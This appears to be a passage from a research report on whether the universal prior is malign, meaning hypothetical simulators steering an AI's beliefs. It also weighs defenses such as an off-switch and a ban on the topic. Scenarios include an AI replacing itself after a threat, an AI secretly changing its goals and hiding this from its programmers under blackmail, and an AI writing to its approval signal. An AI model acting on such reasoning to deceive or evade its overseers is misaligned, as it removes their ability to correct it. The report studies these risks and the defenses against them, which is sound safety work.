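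She illustrates this with a story. A being of great intelligence wakes in a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards call it the Holy One and say they summoned it because creatures from the Abyss are about to break into their world. The Holy One wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the laws of this world better than the wizards do, but the laws don't explain why it is the Holy One and not a wizard or some water in the sea. Then it realizes that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. Being in such a simulation would do little to explain the world's laws, but it would explain very well why it is the Holy One. So it decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

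A milkmaid would find this explanation less convincing, because simulators have little reason to target her. If she did come to believe in simulators, she might believe in different ones with different aims. Yet she and the Holy One live in the same world, which either is or isn't a simulation. Sharing what they know about that world wouldn't end their disagreement, because the disagreement comes from each of them asking "why am I me?" Kosoy considers this a failure of Cartesian reasoning.

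Kosoy made the same case to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The ordinary hypothesis doesn't explain why the AI is this machine rather than a clump of dust, so it needs extra bits to specify that. The simulation hypothesis does explain it, because this machine is the one the attackers wanted to influence. If that makes the simulation hypothesis 100 bits shorter, it is favored by 2^100 (about 10^30) to 1.

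One reply is that the AI would soon correct its beliefs, because a pointer of a few thousand bits can lead to only a few thousand bits' worth of mistakes, which isn't many for a machine that makes billions of predictions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* answers that data quickly eliminate hypotheses that predict badly, but may take a long time to separate the few that predict well. A malign hypothesis that starts 500 bits ahead of the true one can keep that lead until an important decision by predicting equally well until then.

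Kosoy gave Filan an example of how the simulators could use that moment. They make the AI expect something wonderful if it replaces itself with a certain other AI, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and nothing wonderful happens, which refutes the simulation hypothesis, but the original AI no longer exists to learn from this. The threat is never tested, because the AI didn't refuse.

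### What physicalism removes

Where in the world its program runs makes no difference to a physicalist agent of Kosoy and Appel's kind, so simulators gain nothing by putting their copy in a place that is easy to describe. In the earlier comparison of a real camera with a simulated one, each universe took 500 bits and the simulation led by 10 bits because its pointer was shorter, so the two are equal once the pointers are removed.

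The simulation hypothesis and the true one would not be equally likely if the simulators' universe were simpler than ours. If its laws took 50 fewer bits to specify, the simulation hypothesis would be 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely, even with no pointers at all. Kosoy accepts that malign hypotheses don't disappear, and claims only that they lose an astronomical advantage over the true one.

One critic replied that this removes only one of the simulators' advantages. They also gain by concentrating on AIs that make important decisions, and he thought that no account of the AI's place in the world would change that. Kosoy asked what a malign hypothesis would then explain about the laws of physics that the true hypothesis doesn't, but it may not need to explain the laws. A physicalist agent counts its own existence as evidence, so it favors universes that are sure to run its program. If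 only one in a billion possible starting conditions for our universe leads to this particular AI, the true hypothesis needs about 30 bits to specify suitable conditions, while simulators who decide to run the AI make its existence much more likely.

Other ways of putting the agent inside its own world give even less protection. Another reviewer of Xu's account expected a good theory of agents that are part of their environment to solve the problem. He reasoned that Solomonoff's guarantees hold in every computable world and fail only when the world contains the predictor or depends on its output. The same critic thought that a predictor with a reflective oracle would have the same problem. This seems right, because reflective agents' hypotheses can contain the agent but are still programs that print its inputs. They must still specify where in the world those inputs come from, and simulators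 can still offer a shorter answer. The same is true of Bensinger's bridge hypotheses if the AI penalizes bridges by their length.

An AI's preferences can also reintroduce bridges. If it cares about physical things such as paperclips, it needs a rule for finding them in its model of physics. Kosoy and Appel warn that simulators can make that rule very short by encoding the scene they want the AI to see in their own universe's simplest particles. An AI that serves "the programmers" has the same problem, because it must find the programmers in its model. If a physicalist designer instead defined the programmers as certain computations, simulated people who fit the definition would count as programmers too.

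### Whether AIs would become physicalists on their own

One reader asked why a capable AI wouldn't see through the Holy One's reasoning, since Kosoy herself had. Kosoy thinks it might, because a Cartesian agent's hypotheses can include a program that reasons as a physicalist and tries to predict the agent's inputs as well as possible. If the program succeeds, the agent will come to rely on it and will reason mostly like a physicalist.

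Kosoy suggests that people may do this. The inner reasoner has to be simpler than the mind that contains it and works less well, so people would use it only where they need it. This might help explain why science took so long to develop, and why people resisted the ideas that the Earth isn't the center of the universe and that humans evolved.

The AI would then be relying on a program whose own goal is to keep its high weight among the AI's hypotheses. Nobody chose that goal to benefit the AI's programmers. Kosoy says this could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire", because the AI would face another agent that doesn't share its aims, as well as the simulators. She thinks two physicalists with the same goals should agree, but the inner reasoners of two different AIs would have different goals. She had not worked out any examples in detail.

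### Whether the belief is a mistake

A bank clerk might hand over money because he wrongly thinks a customer has a gun. Training clerks to recognize guns prevents that kind of robbery, but not one where the customer does have a gun, because the clerk's belief is then correct and the robber still gets the money.

If 1 percent of all the AIs that receive a certain set of inputs are in simulations, but each is 99.9 percent sure that it is in one, their priors are distorted. Wyeth and Kosoy have this error in mind, and a better model of the self could correct it. If 99.9 percent of these AIs really are in simulations, their belief is accurate, and a better model of the self would make them more confident of it. The few AIs outside simulations would still do what the simulators want. Yudkowsky is concerned with this second case, since he expects superintelligences to run the simulations if AIs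 are good enough at predicting them.

Kosoy agrees that such a belief can be rational. She imagines an AI discovering that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, has exactly the value simulators would prefer. She thinks the AI would then be completely rational to reason about the simulators. She objects only when the AI's sole evidence is its surprise at being itself.

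The distinction is less clear when the AIs are in different possible universes, because any percentage of them depends on how much weight each universe gets. Solomonoff induction takes those weights from the universal prior, so by its own standard its belief in a simulation can't be a mistake. This was roughly Wyeth's old position. His new one depends on the fact that reasoners are physical, which people know without using the prior.

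One of Wyeth's readers argued that any prior with the wrong weights would have this problem. If an AI gives some universe a thousand times the weight it deserves, the inhabitants can simulate the AI and offer it a reward for giving up its own world. Wyeth answered that experience corrects the prior when the reward doesn't arrive, but that threats can remain credible longer, because an AI that obeys never sees whether anyone would have carried them out. The reader replied that the AI might already have handed over everything. Wyeth's answer therefore works only when the AI can reverse its decision, which it can't do in most of the cases under dispute.

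### Counting copies

The number of simulated oracles swayed Matolcsi's oracle, and his argument doesn't depend on any assumption about pointers or Cartesian hypotheses. A naturalized reasoner is open to the same influence unless it has a suitable rule for reasoning about copies of itself. Bensinger listed anthropic reasoning as an unsolved part of naturalized induction, so an AI could be fully naturalized and still use the self-indication assumption, which would make it more convinced by a million simulations than by a thousand.

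Kosoy and Appel's agent would not, because in their theory the number of copies means nothing. But simulators could still influence it. Suppose an agent of this kind cares only about its own experiences and, as in the original theory, only about its best-off copy. If it keeps the Earth, its loss is 0.2. If it gives the Earth away, its loss is 0.7, unless there is a simulator who rewards a simulated copy with a perfect life for making this choice, in which case its loss is 0. With a probability q that the simulator exists, the expected loss from giving the Earth away is

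0.7 × (1 − q).

This is less than 0.2 if q is above about 71 percent. The agent keeps the Earth at a q of 1 percent and gives it away at 90 percent. The simulator needs only one copy, and extra copies don't help it. The theory therefore prevents a simulator from making up for a small probability with a large number of copies, but it doesn't protect an AI that already has good reason to think the simulator exists.

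Matolcsi's farmer and Kosoy's milkmaid can both reasonably doubt a simulation story that convinces the powerful mind beside them, because nobody would bother to simulate their lives. Matolcsi points out that it wouldn't be enough for the oracle and the humans to agree, because simulating all of humanity on Earth would still take few resources compared with those in the future of a universe. The oracle, the farmer and the President could all believe, perhaps correctly, that they are in a simulation together.

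### What would decide between them

Kosoy conjectures, but has not proved, that physicalist agents would come to agree with each other. Kosoy hopes for a version of a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Aumann showed that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Kosoy's reason for the conjecture is that physicalist agents could have the same prior, while Cartesian agents don't, because each has a prior over its own inputs.

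Such a theorem would rule out an AI being 99.9 percent sure that it is in a simulation while another physicalist with the same information about the world gives this a probability of 1 percent. It wouldn't determine which of them has to change their estimate. It also might not apply to human programmers, who aren't ideal physicalists.

To measure how much physicalism protects an AI, someone would first have to write down the simplicity prior that Kosoy and Appel left unspecified. Then, for one AI with one record of inputs, they could compare the weight of the universes in which simulators control what it sees next with the weight of the others, once with pointers and once without. Kosoy's critic estimated that safeguards that depend on the AI noticing its own uncertainty need the honest hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones, which means at least a billionth of their weight.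 By that standard, Kosoy would be right that physicalism makes a practical difference if removing the pointers reduced the gap from, say, 100 bits to 20, but if it stayed above 30, her critic would be right that an agent's view of itself isn't enough.

Neither the theorem nor this calculation would rebut Yudkowsky's argument, because it doesn't depend on a distorted prior. In the example of the agent deciding whether to give the Earth away, the decision depends on q, which depends on what superintelligences could do and would choose to do.

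## Whether anyone could and would run the simulations

So far this report has used an invented number for q, the probability that a simulator exists. Nobody can observe simulators, so an estimate of q has to start from what they would need to succeed. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth lists six requirements for Adversaria, the simulators' universe, and two for Predictoria, the universe of the AI they want to influence.

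Most of these demands weaken the argument without refuting it. Only a demand that no computable universe can meet would refute it. The universal prior adds up the weights of all programs, so if only one simple universe in a thousand meets a demand, the simulators' total weight falls by a factor of a thousand, or about 10 bits. Six such independent demands would reduce it by about 60 bits, nearly as much as the 66-bit gap in Cohen's original estimates.

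### What the simulators would need

Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there unaided and early. Wyeth adds that if life evolves late, the simple fixes seem to fail. For example, a program could wait for intelligent beings to appear before reading its output, but it would need a definition of intelligence to recognize them, and it could use that definition to find the AI directly.

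The simulators also need a lot of computing power. A critic of Christiano's argument wrote in 2018 that they would have to simulate many possible universes to find the places where someone makes important decisions with the universal prior, and might have to simulate their own universe to learn which output channels to use. In return they would get a little influence over someone else's beliefs. The critic thought they might prefer to use the computing power for something they value directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

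Christiano replied that the simulators wouldn't need very many resources in total, because they can predict a camera's record once and then send it through many channels. He added that it wouldn't matter much if simulators in 90 percent of universes found the work too hard. But he conceded that sometimes only an exact simulation of history would predict the record well, and that this could take a great deal of resources. Suppose the simulators use a simpler model that leaves 100 yes-or-no details of the record to chance. The program for the real camera computes the history exactly and gets all 100 right, so it gains a factor of 2^100 in probability over theirs.

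For this reason, Christiano accepted that the universal prior might be harmless once it has been updated on real data. An AI that can only reason about the prior doesn't have this protection. It can't compute the exact history either, so it can't check whether the simulators got those 100 details right.

Simulators must also want to influence other universes. Wyeth suspects that caring about this is a philosophical mistake, but leaves the argument for later. The blogger nostalgebraist suggested in 2024 that self-interest might also hold simulators back. The inhabitants of a simple universe presumably want to know which program they are living in, just as we do. If they send out misleading messages, they use up scarce resources and help create a multiverse in which beings like them get misled. They would need some reason to think that they will never be misled themselves.

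This objection is somewhat plausible for simulators who use a logical decision theory, because they might all decide to leave each other's beliefs alone. But a civilization that no longer needs to guess where it is isn't threatened by other civilizations' messages, so it could safely mislead younger ones.

### Rival simulators

If many civilizations try to influence the same AI, they may have to coordinate. Wyeth thinks this could be hard because each lives in a computable universe and has no access to the universal prior, so they may struggle to reason about one another. The critic from 2018 thought that rivals with opposing values would leave each group with too little influence to be worth the trouble.

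Christiano answered that this reasoning undermines itself. If few groups bother to manipulate the prior, each that does gets a lot of influence, so more will join. They stop joining only when the influence is no longer worth the effort, and by then manipulators hold most of the weight.

For example, suppose that the honest programs have a total weight of 1, that each group of simulators uses 1 unit of resources to add a weight of 0.001, and that full control of the AI is worth 1,000,000 units. The first group gets about a thousandth of the control, worth nearly 1,000 units. Groups keep joining until each share is worth only 1 unit, which happens when there are 999,000 groups. Together they then have 99.9 percent of the weight. This assumes that enough groups exist and that a small share of the weight brings a proportional share of the control.

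The groups' efforts might still cancel out if they wanted opposite things. Dai doubts that an AI in this position would simply assume that they cancel out, since it would have a strong reason to work out what the simulators favor on average. Christiano expects the groups to agree on a compromise and promote it together, though he says few people share this view.

### Nobody inside a program can use the universal prior

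Wyeth sets two requirements for Predictoria that are hard to meet together. It has to be computable, and preferably simple, because each extra bit in its description doubles the number of universes the simulators must cover to be sure of including it. Twenty extra bits would multiply their work by about a million. Predictoria's AI also has to be able to reason about Adversaria. A Solomonoff inductor does this automatically, since it runs every program, but no computable universe can contain one.

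According to nostalgebraist, this is also a problem for anyone who wants to manipulate the universal prior. Christiano's simulators search other universes for people who use it. But the simulators live inside a program, so they can search only universes that a program can simulate, and nobody in those universes can use the universal prior. The most they can find is people who use a computable approximation.

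The simulators can affect the true prior, because their own program is part of it, but they can't calculate which effects they would like to have. If people use an approximation instead, the simulators can calculate what those users will do, but it isn't clear that they can affect the approximation.

One reason is speed. People who want answers soon would choose a method that favors fast programs, and a universe that has to run for billions of years before anyone in it sends a message is a very slow program. Suppose the method charges one bit for each doubling of the running time. A program that takes 2^400 steps to produce its first output would then start 400 bits behind one that answers at once. (A program that simulates our own universe in order to read one camera would be far behind too, so the method would probably rely on some cheaper model of the camera.)

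Another reason is that simulators who look for their own influence end up simulating themselves. They simulate a second universe, where someone runs an approximation of the prior, which includes a simulation of the simulators' universe. Most of the computation in each layer goes to irrelevant galaxies and programs, so each layer runs much slower than the one outside it. If it runs a hundred times slower, the copy of the simulators two layers down advances one step for every 10,000 of theirs. After a billion steps, they can watch their own history only up to step 100,000. By the time they see the AI read a message from their universe, they will have sent it long ago and can't change it.

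He acknowledged that simulators could reason about the future instead of simulating it. They might guess that a channel someone has read before will be read again. Deciding what to write there would be much harder, because they would have to forecast another civilization's politics and technology far into the future.

The manipulation works only if there is a gap between the power needed to use a prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to steer it. According to nostalgebraist, if simulators could predict everything the prior's users would conclude, the users could discard the rest of their programs and consult only the simulators.

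### Whether the gap exists

A commenter replied that such gaps are common. If a government hires ten experts to advise it on a decision, one of them can gain influence by guessing how officials will choose whom to trust and what the other nine are bad at. She doesn't need a replica of the government and its experts to make these guesses. Simulators could likewise make a good guess about the universal prior without computing it, and theorists can treat a very good guess as exact, as physicists often do.

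nostalgebraist's answer was that this is safe only when a small error has a small effect. Air has very little viscosity, but a theory that sets it to zero leaves out the thin boundary layer around an airplane wing, and gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. He suspected that the universal prior is like this. The simulators' version of the prior is an approximation. It contains universes whose inhabitants use a coarser approximation, which contains universes with a still coarser one, and so on. The conclusions at the top depend on the entire series, and he didn't know whether the errors stay small all the way down or eventually swamp everything.

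The commenter compared this to a chess program, which has to model an opponent who is modeling it. Some chess programs stop this regress after a few layers by treating the players' further moves as random, and they still play well. The commenter therefore thought it reasonable to start by assuming that coarse inner layers do little harm, but wasn't extremely confident.

Reflective oracles offer a way to avoid the series, because they let agents reason about a prior that contains them. Another participant thought that the simulators' messages might then turn into noise. If the simulators look up what they will send and then send the opposite, the oracle's only consistent answer is that each digit is equally likely. If they try to send whatever the oracle predicts, many answers are consistent and nothing determines which one it gives. The commenter pointed out that if only two of 2^100 possible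 messages are consistent, the oracle has still provided 99 bits of information. The arithmetic is right, but simulators who can't choose between the two messages may not gain much from that information. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that would settle the matter.

The objection shows that the argument about the exact universal prior doesn't carry over to real AIs without further work. The objection is weaker when an AI believes in simulators because of a general argument, without giving program length a special role. The oracle in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) only has to judge that someone would probably want to simulate oracles like itself, and it never computes a universal prior. Whoever simulates it only has to know that many oracles will reason this way.

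### Which AI the simulators should pay

Simulators of this kind still have to decide what to simulate, and in 2024 Matolcsi and Soares disagreed about how hard that is when discussing the friendly version of the plan. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes that humans who survive the arrival of advanced AI give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares the humans in its simulation. To earn the reward, an AI must change its own code so that it will never harm the humans, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. It loses the reward if it starts testing whether it is in one.

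Soares had argued that simulators have no particular reason to reward kindness, and might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well or for making corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that the descendants of a civilization like ours are among the most likely to simulate a world like ours, and that they would probably care about humans.

Soares also doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to do it. He used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. Someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of survival may just be uncertain about an outcome that is already nearly fixed, so the estimate doesn't imply that humanity survives in 20 percent of the branches that start from today. If survival would take 75 coin flips all landing the right way, he estimated, the survivors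 could hardly obtain a single star for people in the other branches, even if they used everything they had.

Matolcsi saw no reason to count only survivors in branches that split off from ours today. The survivors only need to be similar enough to us to have thought of the same plan, so they could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago and handled AI much better. Soares answered that survivors in such a distant branch wouldn't know which AI killed us. It might want paperclips or giant gold obelisks, and they would have to divide their resources among all the kinds of AI they couldn't rule out.

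Each unresolved yes-or-no question about the AI halves what the survivors can offer it. Soares puts a single star system at roughly 10^−24 of the resources within humanity's reach. If the survivors set aside a billionth of those resources, they have 10^15 star systems to give away. With 20 unresolved questions, there are about a million possible AIs, and each can get a billion star systems. With 50, there are about 10^15 possible AIs, and each gets at most one star system. With 100, each gets less than 10^−15 of a star system.

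He compared the survivors' task to describing a gas that someone once compressed into the corner of a box and then released. It's easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the particles, but far harder to invent one that would gather in the corner again if time ran backward. Similarly, simulators can produce plausible worlds, but almost none will be worlds that physics really produces.

### Whether the AI can tell the difference

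Matolcsi thought none of this mattered as long as the AI couldn't tell a plausible world from a real one. He imagined a universe with just two AIs, a real one that wants paperclips and a simulated one that wants corkscrews. Neither knows which of them is real. Each is told that if it gives up a planet, it will get ten in return if it is simulated and nothing if it is real. He expected both to give up the planet, even though the simulated world is quite different from the real one.

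Soares objected that the argument depends on telling the AIs that they are the only two. A real AI would weigh the simple hypothesis that it is in an ordinary physical world against the hypothesis that simulators chose its world out of 2^N candidates, which takes N more bits to specify. Matolcsi replied that the AI doesn't know which worlds are likely to arise from physics either. It sees a planet with a certain gravity and a species with two eyes, and each such fact is as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so both hypotheses need the N bits and they cancel. If half of all civilizations succeed and each successful one runs two simulations of a failure, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, and the AI should assign a probability of two thirds to being in a simulation.

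A small example suggests that they were describing different AIs. Suppose a thousand kinds of world look equally plausible, but physics produces only one of them, kind A. There are 500 real AIs, all in A worlds. The simulators don't know which kind is real, so they run 1,000 simulations, one of each kind. If an AI in an A world doesn't know either, it should reason that 1,000 of the 1,500 AIs are simulated, which again gives two thirds. If it has worked out that only A worlds are real, it compares the 500 real AIs with the one simulated AI in an A world, and puts the probability that it is simulated at 0.2 percent.

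Matolcsi's plan therefore depends on the AI knowing no more about physics and history than the simulators do. He finds this easy to believe, since the AI is young and its simulators control galaxies. Soares was thinking of an AI that expects its observations to have a simple explanation and trusts that it is in a world that provides one, even though it can't do the calculation to check. He admitted that this step felt like an inelegant trick, and that nobody has a proper theory of how a mind much smaller than the universe should reason. Naturalized induction would have to supply that theory. Matolcsi and Soares didn't resolve their disagreement in that exchange, but they offered to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would say.

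A hostile simulator faces the same uncertainty about its target, but may need far fewer resources. Survivors who keep their promise have to hand over real planets. In probable environment hacking, the simulator only has to run the simulations, because the AI believes that it is already serving its programmers. If a simulation used a millionth of a planet instead of ten planets, the same resources would cover ten million times as many candidates, or 23 more unresolved questions. A simulator who doesn't care which AI it captures can also simulate only the most common kinds.

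### Why the simulators might not follow through

The simulated AIs also have to believe that someone will run the simulations and hand over the promised reward. Dai pointed out that nobody today can bind people in the far future. A child might promise to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, but he would ignore the promise as an adult. Matolcsi hoped that his future self would honor a promise to spend a very small fraction of his wealth, but worried that if he only promised to think about it, he would find reasons to keep the wealth once he and his friends were safe. Another reader noted that the AI can't predict what those people will decide either. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will hand over the reward, an offer of ten planets is still good enough.

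An AI that spares the Earth may lose more than one planet. It can't turn the Earth into a factory, so it might launch its first spacecraft a year later. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies permanently out of reach. That is about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so he thinks the survivors could compensate the AI for the loss.

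Lucius Bushnaq, another reader, objected that a victorious AI can run simulations too. Suppose humans win in one civilization out of 100 and run 1,000 simulations in which they reward mercy. The 99 AIs that win elsewhere can cancel this if each runs about ten simulations of young AIs that pursue their own goals without interference. Those simulations can be short and crude, since they only have to fool a young AI. Matolcsi had already raised this possibility and said he didn't know how to reason about it.

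He replied that ideal agents might well see through the simulations and consider only how much each side can offer. But the first AI to take over may not be an ideal agent, he said, and descendants of its creators could be the first simulators it thinks of. This reply supports both his plan and the worry about hostile simulators, because an AI that acts on the first simulation story it finds convincing would be easy for anyone to influence, possibly without running a simulation.

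### Which AIs the argument reaches

One of the earliest responses to Christiano was that he had made the problem sound too exotic. Any realistic AI is much simpler than its environment, so it can't simulate the environment and has to reason about it abstractly. If there is a convincing case that an alien superintelligence has strong reasons to simulate the AI, a rational AI will accept it, whether or not it was programmed with a universal prior. An AI that learns its goals by observing people could then conclude that the "people" are the alien's creations and really want whatever the alien wants.

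The reply accepted part of this. For now, the problem probably prevents anyone from analyzing an AI formally, and every credible method for working out what people want seems to use something like the universal prior. But the problem may disappear once researchers understand such systems better.

Others think that the argument applies only to designs that nobody is building. On this view, the typical victim has a separate component that estimates where the AI is most likely to be and acts on the answer without further thought. They expect that an AI developed from a language model trained by reinforcement learning would be more likely to consider the simulators, notice what they were trying to do, and disregard them, as people do. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* includes a post by Charlie Steiner whose title accepts the argument and then adds, "It's not a big deal." Wyeth suspects that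 the universal prior isn't malign in practice, but isn't sure whether the question is purely academic.

An AI might also not care about arguments that it is in a simulation. Matolcsi observes that some people are very shrewd about politics and deception but would never give up anything real because of an argument about simulations. If an AI were like them, his plan would fail, but the AI would also be protected from hostile simulators.

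### Language models as approximations

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims to prove that training a language model approximates the universal prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. If so, language models might inherit the universal prior's vulnerability to manipulation by simulators.

The proof relies on the fact that a good predictor can compress text. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/4 takes 2 bits to record, and one that it gives 1/1,024 takes 10. For any text x, Wan and Mei build programs that contain the compressed text, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed that the model uses to continue it. They add up 2^(−program length) over all possible seeds to get a computable prior. This can't exceed the universal prior, because its programs are only some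 of those that produce x. As training improves the model's predictions, the compressed text gets shorter and the computable prior rises toward the universal one.

The programs also have to contain the model, which is far longer than most texts. Wan and Mei avoid this by building the trained weights into the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to any program's length. The theory allows any universal machine, but this choice makes the result very weak here. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits, while the debate over simulators depends on differences of 10 to 70 bits.

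Being less than the universal prior is also nothing special, because the same construction works for any computable predictor, including one that treats every word as equally likely. When Wan and Mei calculate what their computable prior predicts for the next word, they get the model's own probability multiplied by a factor that is the same for every word, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are made to add up to one. So the calculation shows that a prior built from the language model makes the same predictions as the model. Their only support for the further claim that these predictions are close to those of the universal prior is that training makes the compressed text shorter.

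Their experiments tested which examples to put in a prompt. They gave models ten examples of a classification task, such as recognizing spam, choosing either those where the model was least confident of the right answer or those where it was most confident. The harder examples worked better in every case. The gain was large for one small model, whose accuracy on spam rose from 77 to 90 percent, and tiny for a larger one, which went from 85.2 to 85.6 percent. This is useful for writing prompts, but a model could show the same pattern without approximating Solomonoff induction.

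More importantly, the programs in Wan and Mei's sum all run the same language model and differ only in their seeds and the text they compress. Christiano's argument depends on programs that compute entire universes, and the proof doesn't show that a language model contains any. A model could still read about simulators, since people have published arguments about them, and Matolcsi wrote his post partly for future AIs to read. In that case, the number of bits needed to specify Adversaria's laws of physics would matter much less than how the model had been trained to treat a clever argument for doing something its users don't want.

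## Ways to keep the AI's choices safe from such beliefs

Designers can guard against an AI's belief in simulators without settling whether any exist. The belief does harm only if the AI thinks of simulators, gives them a high probability, and acts on the belief before anyone can stop it, so a defense can work at any of these three points. A defense at the last point is the easiest to understand because it needs no theory of how the AI forms its beliefs.

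### A switch the programmers can press

On Arbital, Yudkowsky advises designers to think twice about any "do what I mean" AI that could cause a catastrophe just because its beliefs about its environment changed. He wants at least one check that depends directly on a sense event, such as a keystroke. Simulators can change who the AI thinks is pressing the key, but the programmers still decide whether the keystroke arrives.

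Suppose the AI is 99.9 percent sure that its programmers are simulated people who want the stars filled with some product. Its design lets it start a large plan only if the source of its instructions wants the plan and a certain input line has carried an "on" signal in the last minute. The AI's belief satisfies the first condition. The signal, however, comes from a switch on the desk of someone who has read the plan and leaves the switch off. The switch blocks the plan whether the AI's belief is true or false, an advantage over any safeguard that only removes false beliefs.

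The drawback is that the AI's goal now refers partly to its own inputs, which brings back the problem of the forged "approve". An AI that can write to the memory where the signal is stored can turn the signal on, and it may think the simulators would approve. So the designers have to keep the switch and its wiring out of the AI's reach.

Somebody also has to notice the problem in time. Christiano thinks a switch can limit the total damage if the AI makes only a few errors of this kind and people correct each one. Even then, a few errors must not be able to cause a disaster, because each error continues until a human intervenes. He calls this requirement "a very hard constraint". He adds that designers face similar constraints for much less exotic reasons, so work on meeting them would be useful even if no AI ever thought about simulators.

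Blackmail could make the problem especially hard to notice. In an example from Arbital, the AI imagines a paperclip maximizer that will do something terrible unless the AI changes its goals to favor paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. If the AI gives in, it can keep proposing sensible plans for as long as it needs to, and the person who can turn it off sees no reason to do so.

### Keeping the AI off the subject

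An AI that never thinks about distant superintelligences can't form beliefs about what they would do. Besides the simulation hypothesis and blackmail, Yudkowsky has two other reasons for wanting an AI to avoid thinking about them. To predict a hostile superintelligence in detail, the AI might have to run something very like one, which could then find a way to take over the AI. The AI might also create conscious beings while modeling an alien civilization, and mistreat them.

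He would apply the ban to every AI except a fully autonomous one, which he calls a Sovereign. He knows of no task for which a more limited AI, such as one that designs batteries, needs to think about distant superintelligences.

Enforcing the ban is harder, because almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to understand whatever might affect its success, and the designers would have to remove this incentive for one subject only. They would also have to block a question from ordinary science, the Fermi paradox, which is the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of aliens in a galaxy with so many planets. An AI that worked on it would soon be thinking about advanced civilizations.

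Christiano considers a ban "pretty futile" for sophisticated AIs, since even humans can imagine these scenarios. This objection is stronger for an AI that learns from human writing, because people have published the arguments. The ban would also have to cover more than the AI's deliberate thoughts. If the AI predicts with something like the universal prior, programs that contain simulators influence its predictions even if it never thinks about simulators.

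Christiano also isn't worried about a hostile mind inside the AI. He thinks it would matter only if speculating about aliens were a far better route to powerful AI than anything developers were already doing, which would mean that development on Earth was extremely slow. He argues that an AI with that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the main question would be whether it judged its own robustness correctly, a problem developers have to solve anyway. He added that raising crazy-sounding concerns on weak grounds makes it harder for others to raise real ones.

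Yudkowsky answered that he meant an AI that is powerful enough to be very dangerous but whose preferences stop it from using most of its power. If that AI models a smaller mind without such preferences, it contains an AI that isn't limited in the same way. This seems a fair answer for an AI of that kind, though it doesn't make the ban any easier to enforce.

He also hopes for alarms that go off when the AI begins to imagine distant superintelligences working out how to hack it. An alarm only has to recognize the thought and alert a human, who can then use the switch. But it must distinguish an AI that is starting to believe the argument from one that is summarizing an article about it. If summaries set off nearly all the alerts, the programmers will probably stop checking them.

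### Taylor's search for a harmless prior

The next group of defenses lets the AI consider simulators but tries to keep their probability low. Jessica Taylor worked through several in her 2017 *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. In her example, people want to know what someone would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room. Instead of waiting, they give a predictor some sensor data and ask it what the person will say at the end of the year. Anyone who controls the prediction can choose the conclusion that they attribute to that person.

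She starts with the anthropic update, which Solomonoff induction can't make on its own. A naturalized version might make it, but aliens could still mislead that version with simulations. If it learned to recognize simulations, they could mislead it with their zoo planets instead.

Taylor then considers weighting each predictor by how much of the universe depends on the decisions people make with it. Suppose there are 10,000 zoo Earths for each natural one. If all the Earths count equally, the predictor is almost certainly in a zoo. But if the natural Earth can influence 1,000,000 units of the universe and each zoo only 1 unit, the zoos together have about 1 percent of the weight.

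This is difficult because the prior must include a measure of importance before the AI has learned anything. If that measure is volume, the aliens can give each zoo access to a large region of space that nobody could live in. If each region counts for 1,000 units, the zoos' share rises to 91 percent, and the aliens have given up nothing they wanted. Taylor was pessimistic about finding a measure without such faults, and reports that Christiano was too.

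A reader replied that nobody has to write this measure by hand, because an agent with the right preferences already cares more about situations where its choices have larger effects. But the reader acknowledged that if the agent learns those preferences by watching a human teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can distort its preferences too.

Another possibility is to penalize computation with a *speed prior*, which gives less weight to slow programs. A program that computes a whole universe with aliens and zoos in it does far more work than predicting one person in a room should require. Taylor doubts that this penalty is enough, because a short, fast program could reason about zoos in general terms, as people do, without computing them. Another reader asked how such a program would know what the aliens wanted the person to say unless it simulated them. Taylor's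 objection therefore depends on whether the program could guess this with little computation and still be accurate enough to match the data.

Her last candidate, which she credits to Christiano, is a neural network without *weight sharing*. A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and many networks use the same weights in many places, which lets them do a lot of computation with a short description. Taylor says that a large enough convolutional network, a weight-sharing type common in image recognition, could simulate the Game of Life and so has the same problem as Solomonoff induction.

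Suppose the rule for updating one cell takes 20 weights. A grid of 100 by 100 cells running for 1,000 steps needs 10 million updates. A network that shares weights can use the same 20 for every update, while one that doesn't needs 200 million, each set correctly. Without sharing, a network would need far more weights to simulate a universe full of aliens than to model the person directly, so Taylor and Christiano think that networks of this kind are probably harmless. But these networks can't reuse in one place what they learned in another, so they are a poor substitute for the networks people use. Language models, for example, apply the same weights to every word. Taylor suggests studying the simpler case, without sharing, to see whether a similar argument could cover networks that share weights.

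### Living with some malign hypotheses

The reader who objected to a handwritten measure of importance proposed splitting the problem into two parts. The first is to bring the description length of the true hypothesis close to that of the malign ones. Designers could let programs refer to the AI's own source code and to known physics using almost no bits. The instruction "find where this code is running" could then replace a long pointer.

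The second part is to act sensibly while both kinds of hypothesis still have significant weight. An AI that learns its goals from a teacher could check where its hypotheses agree about what the teacher will do. Attackers would presumably keep a malign hypothesis accurate until some late moment. The AI would then mostly disregard the times when its hypotheses disagree, and pursue whatever the teacher seems to want before those times.

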